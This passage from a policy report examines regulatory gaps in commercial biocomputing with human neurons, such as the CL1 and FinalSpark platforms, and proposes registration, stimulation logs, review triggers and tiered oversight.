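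China has gone furthest towards monitoring the tissue itself. In April 2025 it issued what the Nuffield Council believes are the world's first ethics guidelines focused on organoids. They call for specialised ethics committees and several methods of checking brain organoids for signs of consciousness, including recordings of electrical activity. In *Ethical Challenges and Governance Strategies for Microphysiological Systems Technology*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) expect the guidelines to place heavier demands on researchers.

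The Chinese guidelines set no numerical thresholds, so a company could record its tissue every week without knowing which result should make it stop. Nobody has a calibrated threshold, as the attempts to apply the perturbational complexity index to cultures showed. The guidelines are also written for organoids, so it is unclear whether they would cover the flat culture in a CL1, even if it had more cells and a richer closed loop than a typical organoid.

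### Selling the machine

If the neurons in a CL1 were meant for a UK patient, the Human Tissue Authority would license the collection of the cells, and the medicines regulator would license the manufacture of the treatment. Neither regime applies to neurons meant for a computer, because nobody puts them into a person.

Under UK patent law, by contrast, a company can already patent an organoid made from reprogrammed cells if it meets the usual tests, such as being new and involving an inventive step. The law is less clear on organoids made from existing embryonic cell lines.

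Selling a computer that contains human neurons might conflict with bans on trading in human tissue. According to Zhao and colleagues, Article 1007 of China's Civil Code prohibits the sale of human cells in any form. Singapore and the Australian states also restrict trade in human tissue, with some exceptions. A seller could argue that it is selling an instrument, or that neurons grown from reprogrammed cells are a manufactured product and were never part of anyone's body. The UK Act supports the second argument because it excludes material created outside the body, but the argument is weaker against a ban that covers human cells "in any form".

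After the sale, the buyer controls the cells. A university that buys a machine probably has a research committee, but a start-up or a hobbyist may not. The seller can limit what the buyer does with the cells through a material transfer agreement, a binding contract whose terms the seller chooses.

### Renting remote access

FinalSpark charges customers about $1,000 a month to use its organoids and gives selected research groups free access. According to the Nuffield Council, which cites *Nature*, users do not have to disclose what they intend to do with the tissue. A company could ask for this information, but none of the rules described here requires it to.

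Remote access also makes it easier for work to escape review. Local committees mostly react to proposals that researchers send them, as the 2025 Asilomar Conference noted. A researcher who rents an organoid brings no cells into the building and houses no animals, so the project may look like ordinary computing and never reach a committee. The operator handles the tissue and knows which pulses it delivered, but only the customer knows their purpose.

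The customer and the tissue may also be in different countries. Suppose a customer at a London university sends pulses to tissue in Switzerland that was grown from an American donor's cells. The donor's consent, the Swiss rules on human material and the university's policies could each govern part of the work, but none of them clearly makes anyone responsible for how the tissue is treated.

### Disposing of the tissue

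Ordinary laboratory safety and waste rules, which exist to protect staff and the public, presumably apply when a culture dies or a company no longer wants it. None of the guidelines described here sets out how to end a culture's life, requires a company to record when it does so, or limits how long it may keep the tissue alive.

The ISSCR guidelines set no time limit for neural organoids, the oldest of which on record have lived for five years. Under the same guidelines, researchers working with embryo models, structures grown from stem cells that imitate an early embryo, must propose a time limit for each project, and an open-ended one is "never appropriate".

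### Does consent to medical research cover commercial computing?

A consent form has to cover who may profit from a donor's cells and, separately, what the cells may be used for. Many forms state that a company might make money from the cells, but a donor who accepts that a company may profit from a new drug has not necessarily agreed to the use of their cells in a computer.

ISSCR recommends that consent forms mention possible commercial applications and research uses. Donors should also learn that their cells could become an immortal cell line that matches them genetically, and that other laboratories may use it for research nobody can fully anticipate. In the United States, the Common Rule requires telling donors, where appropriate, whether their samples may be used for profit and whether they will receive a share. Under these rules, donors learn more about profit than about the purposes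 their cells may serve, because the uses they hear about are mostly kinds of research.

The invented wordings below show how much can depend on a few words. The answers are based on a plain reading of each phrase, and a court or ethics committee might disagree.

| The donor agreed to | Studying how neurons learn | Renting out neurons for computing |
|---|---|---|
| "Research into neurological disease" | Doubtful, unless it helps to explain a disease | No |
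| "Medical research, including by companies" | Probably | Doubtful |
| "Any research, including commercial research" | Yes | Only if the customer is doing research |
| "Research and commercial products, including computers that contain living neurons" | Yes | Yes |

The first three wordings become harder to apply as the technology succeeds. While most customers are scientists, an operator can plausibly describe its service as research. If customers start renting neurons to sort images or control robots, that description is no longer true, even though the cells and the consent form have not changed.

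Some donors would care about the difference. Speakers at the 2025 Asilomar Conference said that people who support stem-cell research might still object to brain organoids, and that biocomputing could trouble those who dislike the idea of "human-machine hybrids". In one US study, some participants felt that donors remained connected to organoids grown from their cells. No evidence supports such a connection, but people can reasonably refuse to donate for reasons that have no scientific basis. In a European study, participants wanted to know the purpose of the research, who would own the tissue and how any profits would be divided.

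The case for broad consent is practical. Cell lines last for decades, and few donors ten years ago could have imagined that organoids would be rented out. Zhao and colleagues give the example of one team making a cell line to model the heart and another later using it to grow neural tissue. Asking the donor again each time would be expensive, and some donors don't want further contact. The UK's Medical Research Council advises researchers to consider generic consent for this reason. The Asilomar participants did not agree on the best approach.

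One compromise is tiered consent, which lets donors choose among types of use at the start, so a donor could accept medical research and refuse computing. Another is dynamic consent, which lets donors update their choices later, usually through a website or an app. The Chinese guidelines call for it when research takes an unexpected direction. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence from ethical, legal, and social points of view* (Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, 2024) discusses "consent for governance", in which donors agree to a system for deciding about future uses rather than to each use. Tiered consent seems the best fit for biocomputing, because it needs only one extra question and no further contact with donors. It can't help with existing cell lines, however. For those, a company should read the original consent form and avoid any line whose donor agreed only to medical research,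 even if the law would allow it to use the cells.

### What happens if a donor withdraws

Donors can easily withdraw while their blood is still in a freezer, because the tissue bank can destroy it. Once the cells have been reprogrammed, it may be impossible to honor the right to withdraw. The Nuffield Council cites Human Tissue Authority guidance on this problem, and HYBRIDA, an EU research project on organoids, also highlighted it.

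Suppose a cell bank has sent one donor's cell line to a dozen laboratories and a biocomputing company, which has grown neurons from it for 200 machines. If the donor withdraws, the bank can stop sending out cells and ask the recipients to destroy their frozen stocks. The transfer agreements determine whether they have to comply, and the bank can only find them all if its records are good enough. ISSCR stresses that cell lines should be traceable, although its main reason is to let researchers report medically important findings to donors.

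The cells in the machines would be a smaller problem than they seem, because neurons in a CL1 live for up to six months. If a company stopped growing replacements, none of the donor's cells would be left after that time, though organoids could last much longer. Published recordings and any decoder trained on the cells' activity would remain, and a company could not remove the cells' contribution from them.

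Records of a cell line's source are often missing, so a bank might not know whose cells it has. This can make it impossible to act on a donor's request to withdraw. Removing donors' names can cause the same problem, and it does not guarantee privacy. The cells still carry the donor's genome, so someone with access to other genetic data might be able to identify the donor.

### Where the gaps are

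Some gaps follow from the wording of a law or guideline. Others are inferred because none of the rules described above mentions the subject. The inferred gaps are less certain, because general laws on product safety, contracts or waste can apply to a biocomputer without naming it.

| Gap | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK tissue regulation does not cover neurons grown from reprogrammed cells | The Human Tissue Act excludes material created outside the body | Legal text |
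| UK animal-research law does not protect human neurons in a dish | The 1986 Act covers living non-human vertebrates and cephalopods | Legal text |
| US human-subject rules usually do not cover work on lines whose donors researchers can't readily identify | The Common Rule's definition of a human subject | Legal text |
| Organoids in culture need no specialised stem-cell review | ISSCR Category 1A | Text of a voluntary guideline |
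| China calls for monitoring of brain organoids but sets no threshold for action | The April 2025 guidelines, as an English commentary describes them | Text of official guidance |
| Bans on selling human cells may or may not apply to a machine that contains them | The bans do not mention such machines | Inferred from silence |
| No one has to check that a training signal is harmless to the tissue | No rule on training signals | Inferred from silence |
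| Remote customers need not state their purpose | No rule on remote access, and FinalSpark does not ask | Inferred from silence |
| A company may keep neural tissue alive indefinitely and need not record how it disposes of it | No rule on lifespan or on records of disposal | Inferred from silence |

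## Rules that commercial biocomputing still needs

The industry these gaps affect is still small. Slashdot's *World-First Biocomputing Platform Hits the Market*, quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that the CL1 costs $35,000, or $20,000 each in racks of 30, and that the first batch was 115 units. Remote access costs $300 a week. Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* reports that remote customers use machines in Melbourne, where Cortical Labs has 120 CL1s. FinalSpark's remote platform in Switzerland is the main alternative.

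In August 2026 the National University of Singapore's medical school, Cortical Labs and the data centre operator DayOne showed guests a rack of 20 CL1s. NUS Medicine (2026) calls it the first such rack operated by someone other than its maker. DayOne says the partners may expand to 1,000 units in one of its commercial data centres, if the technology works and regulators approve. That would be more than eight times the size of the Melbourne facility. Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) puts the technology years or decades away from challenging mainstream chips, so there is probably time to write rules before most of the growth.

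### 200,000 neurons or 800,000?

Published estimates of the number of neurons in a CL1 range from 200,000 to about 8 million. Tech Times UK's *Singapore Unveils 20-Unit Biological Computer Rack Using About 16 Million Neurons* (2026) implies 800,000 per machine, as does *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), whose experiments ran on Cortical Labs' cloud service. Information Age gives 200,000, which would put the Singapore rack at 4 million. Schottlender and colleagues list about 8 million for a single CL1.

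The lowest figure has the best support because Zhou and colleagues, who include scientists from the company, report in their methods putting 200,000 neurons on each chip. The figure of 800,000 probably comes from DishBrain, since Medianet (2023) used it for that system before the CL1 went on sale. At 200,000 neurons per chip, the Singapore rack probably has about 4 million neurons and the Melbourne facility about 24 million, assuming that every chip started with the same number of cells and that all the cells survived. The university, which also grows the cells for the Singapore rack, has not announced a count.

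### Ethics inside the companies

Spichak reports that Cortical Labs and FinalSpark work with bioethicists. Thomas Hartung, who works on biocomputing at Johns Hopkins University, goes further and has an ethicist sit in on all of his laboratory's meetings. This is inexpensive, and the ethicist can catch a problem while an experiment is still easy to change. But attending meetings doesn't give the ethicist the power to stop anything, and remote customers plan their experiments outside those meetings.

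Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs discussed what the company would do if a system were conscious in New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers*. He thought this very unlikely and wanted a "very tiered approach." He also pointed out that people already experiment on animals that he believes have some consciousness, so consciousness might not rule out further testing. The comparison is fair, but outside rules and ethics boards limit what researchers may do to animals. A company that wants its tissue judged by the standard for animals should also accept outside review.

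Kagan and colleagues proposed a fuller framework in their 2023 review. Its steps are, in order, to agree on what words such as "sentience" and "agency" mean, to find objective measures of the properties that matter morally, and to work out which uses bring the most benefit for the least risk. They favour "anticipatory governance" over early restrictions, with researchers consulting the public and adjusting the rules as the technology develops. They also cite the subsidiarity principle, under which researchers should run a test on whatever has the lowest moral status. They use it to argue for cultures over animals, but it is equally a reason to choose a flat culture over a complex organoid when either would do.

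The framework's weakness is that its third step waits for the first two, and Kagan and colleagues expect that the right measures will probably emerge only as the technology develops further. A company could therefore follow the framework and never reach a point where it had to stop. Provisional triggers for outside review would solve this, as long as researchers replaced them when better measures appeared. Someone without a stake in the result should choose the triggers, since Kagan declares patents, employment and shares in Cortical Labs.

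### Monitoring that increases with complexity

Others want scrutiny to increase as the tissue develops. The ethicist Lomax Boyd, who co-wrote the proposal to build up from simple cultures, says in the University of Melbourne's *Cells in a dish can play games, but are they aware?* that such work could also guide decisions about which systems deserve ethical consideration. *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* (Prabhune, 2025) reports that participants at the 2025 Asilomar meeting discussed simple tests that scientists could run as continuing checks. At the meeting, the legal scholar Nita Farahany called for "continual governance", including advisory panels with members from patients' families and advocacy groups.

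The same panellists agreed that organoids are not conscious, using definitions that involve forming and keeping memories. Those definitions don't fit phenomenal consciousness, since a person who can't form lasting memories still has experiences. They would also create a problem for this industry, because a company that wants useful trained tissue has good reason to make its memories last, which would bring the tissue closer to meeting the definitions.

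*Beyond mimicry* (Niazi, 2026) proposes a single set of tests for digital and biological systems, covering the complexity of a system's responses, its global workspace, its agency and whether it has internalised norms. The first three tests could be adapted to tissue, but a cell culture that steers towards simulated food has no norms to test.

The Nuffield Council's *Neural Organoids* calls new legislation premature and disproportionate for now, but recommends that the government keep the question under review and examine how such technologies could be regulated later. That is reasonable for university research, where committees and funders already have some influence, but it leaves more of a gap in oversight for a self-funded start-up that rents neurons.

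### The case against "brain farming"

The most restrictive proposal is to act before the industry is established. Its advocates use "brain farming" to mean the commercial use of possibly conscious new systems for their computing power. They suggest, as one option, a global moratorium on the widespread sale of products like the CL1.

Some advocates of rules for commercial biocomputing compare the risk to factory farming. If welfare precautions cost money, a company that pays for them can lose customers to one that doesn't, and reform gets harder once many businesses depend on the product. These advocates separate research from commercialisation and leave open whether the research should continue. They accept that today's devices may have little or no moral value.

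It's much easier to ban a product that nobody sells yet, but a moratorium on all neuron-based computers is harder to justify. Today's cultures aren't sentience candidates, and some of the drug tests it would stop might spare animals. A narrower ban would keep most of the benefit. Governments could forbid the sale or rental of tissue that meets Birch's brainstem rule. None of the machines described so far meets it, so the ban would cost the industry almost nothing today, and it would already be in force when a company first had a financial reason to oppose it.

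### What should trigger an outside review

The comparison and tiered scheme below are this report's own, based on the proposals above. No regulator or company has adopted either one.

| Trigger | Likely false alarms | Likely misses | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron count | Large cultures with little organisation | A small organoid with a working brainstem | Spread the cells over more chips, or quote the lowest estimate |
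| Tissue type, such as several connected brain regions | Joined regions that barely exchange signals | Cortical tissue whose arousal comes from electronics | Choose a label that the rule doesn't mention |
| Brainstem-like function | A flat culture that gets an arousing drug every morning | Tissue that stays in a wake-like state all the time | Keep the arousal signal constant, so that no cycles appear |
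| Closed-loop learning | Tissue that learns in the way an isolated spinal cord does | Complex tissue that nobody has trained | Credit the software, or never run the control experiments |
| Indicator scores | Loosely worded indicators that almost any culture meets | Properties that nobody has tested for | Leave the tests undone, or hire a friendly assessor |
| Linked units | Separate cultures whose answers a program adds up | A single large organoid | Leave the customer's software to make the link |

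Neuron count is the worst of the six. The cerebellum shows that a large number of neurons is weak evidence of consciousness, and the published counts for the CL1 differ by a factor of 40. Whether a threshold of 500,000 neurons would cover the machine depends on which estimate is used. A public register should still include the count, because it helps show how much tissue a company keeps.

Tissue labels are nearly as unreliable. NUS Medicine used the term "brain-like organoids" when it announced the Singapore rack, and Spichak calls DishBrain's flat layer a "2D brain organoid". A rule based on tissue type should classify tissue by which cells and regions are present and how they connect, whatever the company calls it.

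The other four triggers are more useful, but companies could avoid several of them by not testing for them. If a company hasn't done a required test by the deadline, the result should count as positive. And if a company advertises that its cells learn, the learning trigger should count as met. Cortical Labs states on its website that its neurons "taught themselves how to play Pong", so it would have to accept a review or change the advertisement.

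Using several triggers together catches more machines but also raises more false alarms. Suppose that each of the six wrongly flags 10% of harmless designs and that these errors are independent. The share of harmless designs that set off at least one trigger is

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47$$

Requiring two triggers would cut this to about 11%, but it would miss a machine whose only warning sign was a working brainstem. It's better to let any one of the last five triggers start a review. To keep costs down, outsiders would first read the company's documents and ask for experiments only if something looked wrong.

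### Three tiers

The tiers depend on what a system does, so the same machine can move between them.

| Duty | Tier 1: flat culture with no shown or advertised learning | Tier 2: organoid trained in a closed loop | Tier 3: multi-region organoid with arousal cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Each design and site | Each batch of tissue | Each organoid, before anyone grows it |
| Stimulation log | The operator keeps it | Assessors get regular summaries | Assessors can read it at any time |
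| Remote customers | Free use within set limits | Only training methods that outsiders have reviewed | None |
| Independent assessment | Spot checks | Before rental starts, then every year | Before growth starts, then at each stage of development |
| Stopping rule | Pause if the culture sets off a trigger | End the penalty signals if the tissue meets two of the eight pain criteria | Pause at any sign of aversion that the ethics board hasn't approved |
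| Disposal | Ordinary laboratory methods, with a record | The same, after a final set of recordings | Silence the tissue first |
| Advertising | No claims of learning | Claims must rest on a controlled experiment | No sale or rental |

The pole-balancing organoids belong in tier 2 because chosen training pulses helped them much more than random ones did, not because of their shape. A CL1 culture that passed an equally good test would belong in tier 2, and the company's current advertising would already qualify it. HIVE would also get a tier 2 review because its units are linked.

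Tier 3 is for tissue in which a living brainstem, or a device that does the same job, regulates arousal. Such tissue would be a sentience candidate under Birch's rule, so research on it would need the ethics-board approval he proposes.

**Registration.** Spichak explains that customers can buy a CL1 and grow their own cells, use one through the cloud, or pay Cortical Labs to run the whole experiment. In the first case the seller may not know what tissue is in the machine, so whoever keeps the cells alive should have to register them. Each entry would give the cell line, the uses its donor agreed to, the types of cell, the number placed on the chip and the date. The date matters because tissue changes as it ages, and Cortical Labs' chief executive told Information Age that the company has kept cells alive for 500 days, far longer than it advertises.

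**Logs of stimulation.** An operator would record the time, place, strength and length of every pulse, and whether it was a task signal, a reward or a penalty. Six months of these records would fit on an ordinary laptop. Eight electrodes that each send 40 pulses a second, DishBrain's top rate for signalling the ball's position, deliver about 28 million pulses a day. At 16 bytes per pulse, six months of nonstop use would take up about 80 gigabytes. The operator could release the full log only to assessors, to protect customers' work.

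**Operators should limit what remote customers can do.** Through *Cortical Cloud*, Cortical Labs invites people to run their own code on living neurons from a web browser and to connect outside sensors. FinalSpark has linked its platform to a language model that can run experiments itself, so the pulses may not come from a person. Every account should have a named person who states the purpose of the work and is responsible for it. The operator's software should also cap the current, the hours of random feedback and any exposure to drugs, and block unapproved links between cultures. These caps can't guarantee the cells' welfare, but they keep customers within a range that someone has reviewed. Customers who need to exceed that range can ask for permission.

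**Independent assessment.** Each company would pay into a common fund, and a public body or research funder would choose the assessors. Ethicists who have written papers with a company can be useful advisers, but they shouldn't also assess it. The panel would need people who understand electrode recordings and people who have studied pain in animals. It would score the tissue and the whole machine separately, and repeat the assessment after any change to the brain regions, the inputs or the links between units.

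A company should publish its **stopping rules** before an experiment starts, because it will be under pressure to explain away warning signs once customers are paying. Stopping would mean ending the task and the feedback but keeping the cells fed, because destroying the tissue straight away would also destroy the evidence and might itself be a harm. The outside panel, not the company, would decide whether to restart.

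**Disposal.** For a flat culture, recording the date and reason is enough. Tier 3 tissue needs more care, because neurons that run short of oxygen can fire abnormally before they die. Staff should stop its activity with a suitable drug before they cut off its supplies. Each company should also set aside money to look after or dispose of its tissue if the company goes bankrupt, since life support costs money even when no one is renting the cells.

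Advertising for biocomputers should be accurate and backed by evidence. Cortical Labs offers customers the chance to "connect directly to the brain", although the product contains no brain. It also calls the CL1 "an ethically superior alternative to animal testing", which can apply only to uses that replace animals. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, notes that the Singapore announcement promised energy savings without giving any figures. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *DayOne Moves Biological Computing From Lab to Server Rack in Singapore* adds that no public benchmark shows a CL1 rack doing the same commercial AI work as a conventional one with less power. A company that tells customers its cells are definitely not conscious should also have to say how it knows.

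### What the rules would cost

Kagan and colleagues worry about "obstructive precautionary measures" that give too little weight to the benefits of the research. Delay is a real drawback, especially for drug testing, and the financial burden of assessments depends on who pays for them. Suppose an assessment costs $50,000, an invented figure. If Cortical Labs rented out all 120 Melbourne machines for a year at $300 a week each, it would take in about $1.9 million, and the assessment would use less than 3% of that. A university laboratory with a single CL1 would pay more for the assessment than for the machine. Assessors should therefore review each design once and let every buyer who uses it as intended rely on the result. Only a buyer who changed the tissue or the training would need a new review.

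A second objection is that formal rules would make people think today's cultures are conscious. That could happen, and it would be a fair criticism of a "register of sentient computers", but not of a register of neural tissue, because listing a culture there implies nothing about whether it is conscious.

Companies might also move to a country with weaker rules. Remote access makes this easier, since customers may not care where the cells are. To discourage such moves, governments could apply the rules to any service sold to their residents, and universities and funders could refuse to pay for unregistered platforms. Neither measure would stop a determined company, but the industry's first customers are mostly researchers, who depend on universities and funders.

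Singapore is a good place to start because the planned expansion to 1,000 units there needs regulatory approval. DayOne says the partners still have to identify suitable frameworks for governance, biosafety and compliance. Regulators could make registration, logs and published stopping rules conditions of approval without waiting for a new law on neural tissue.
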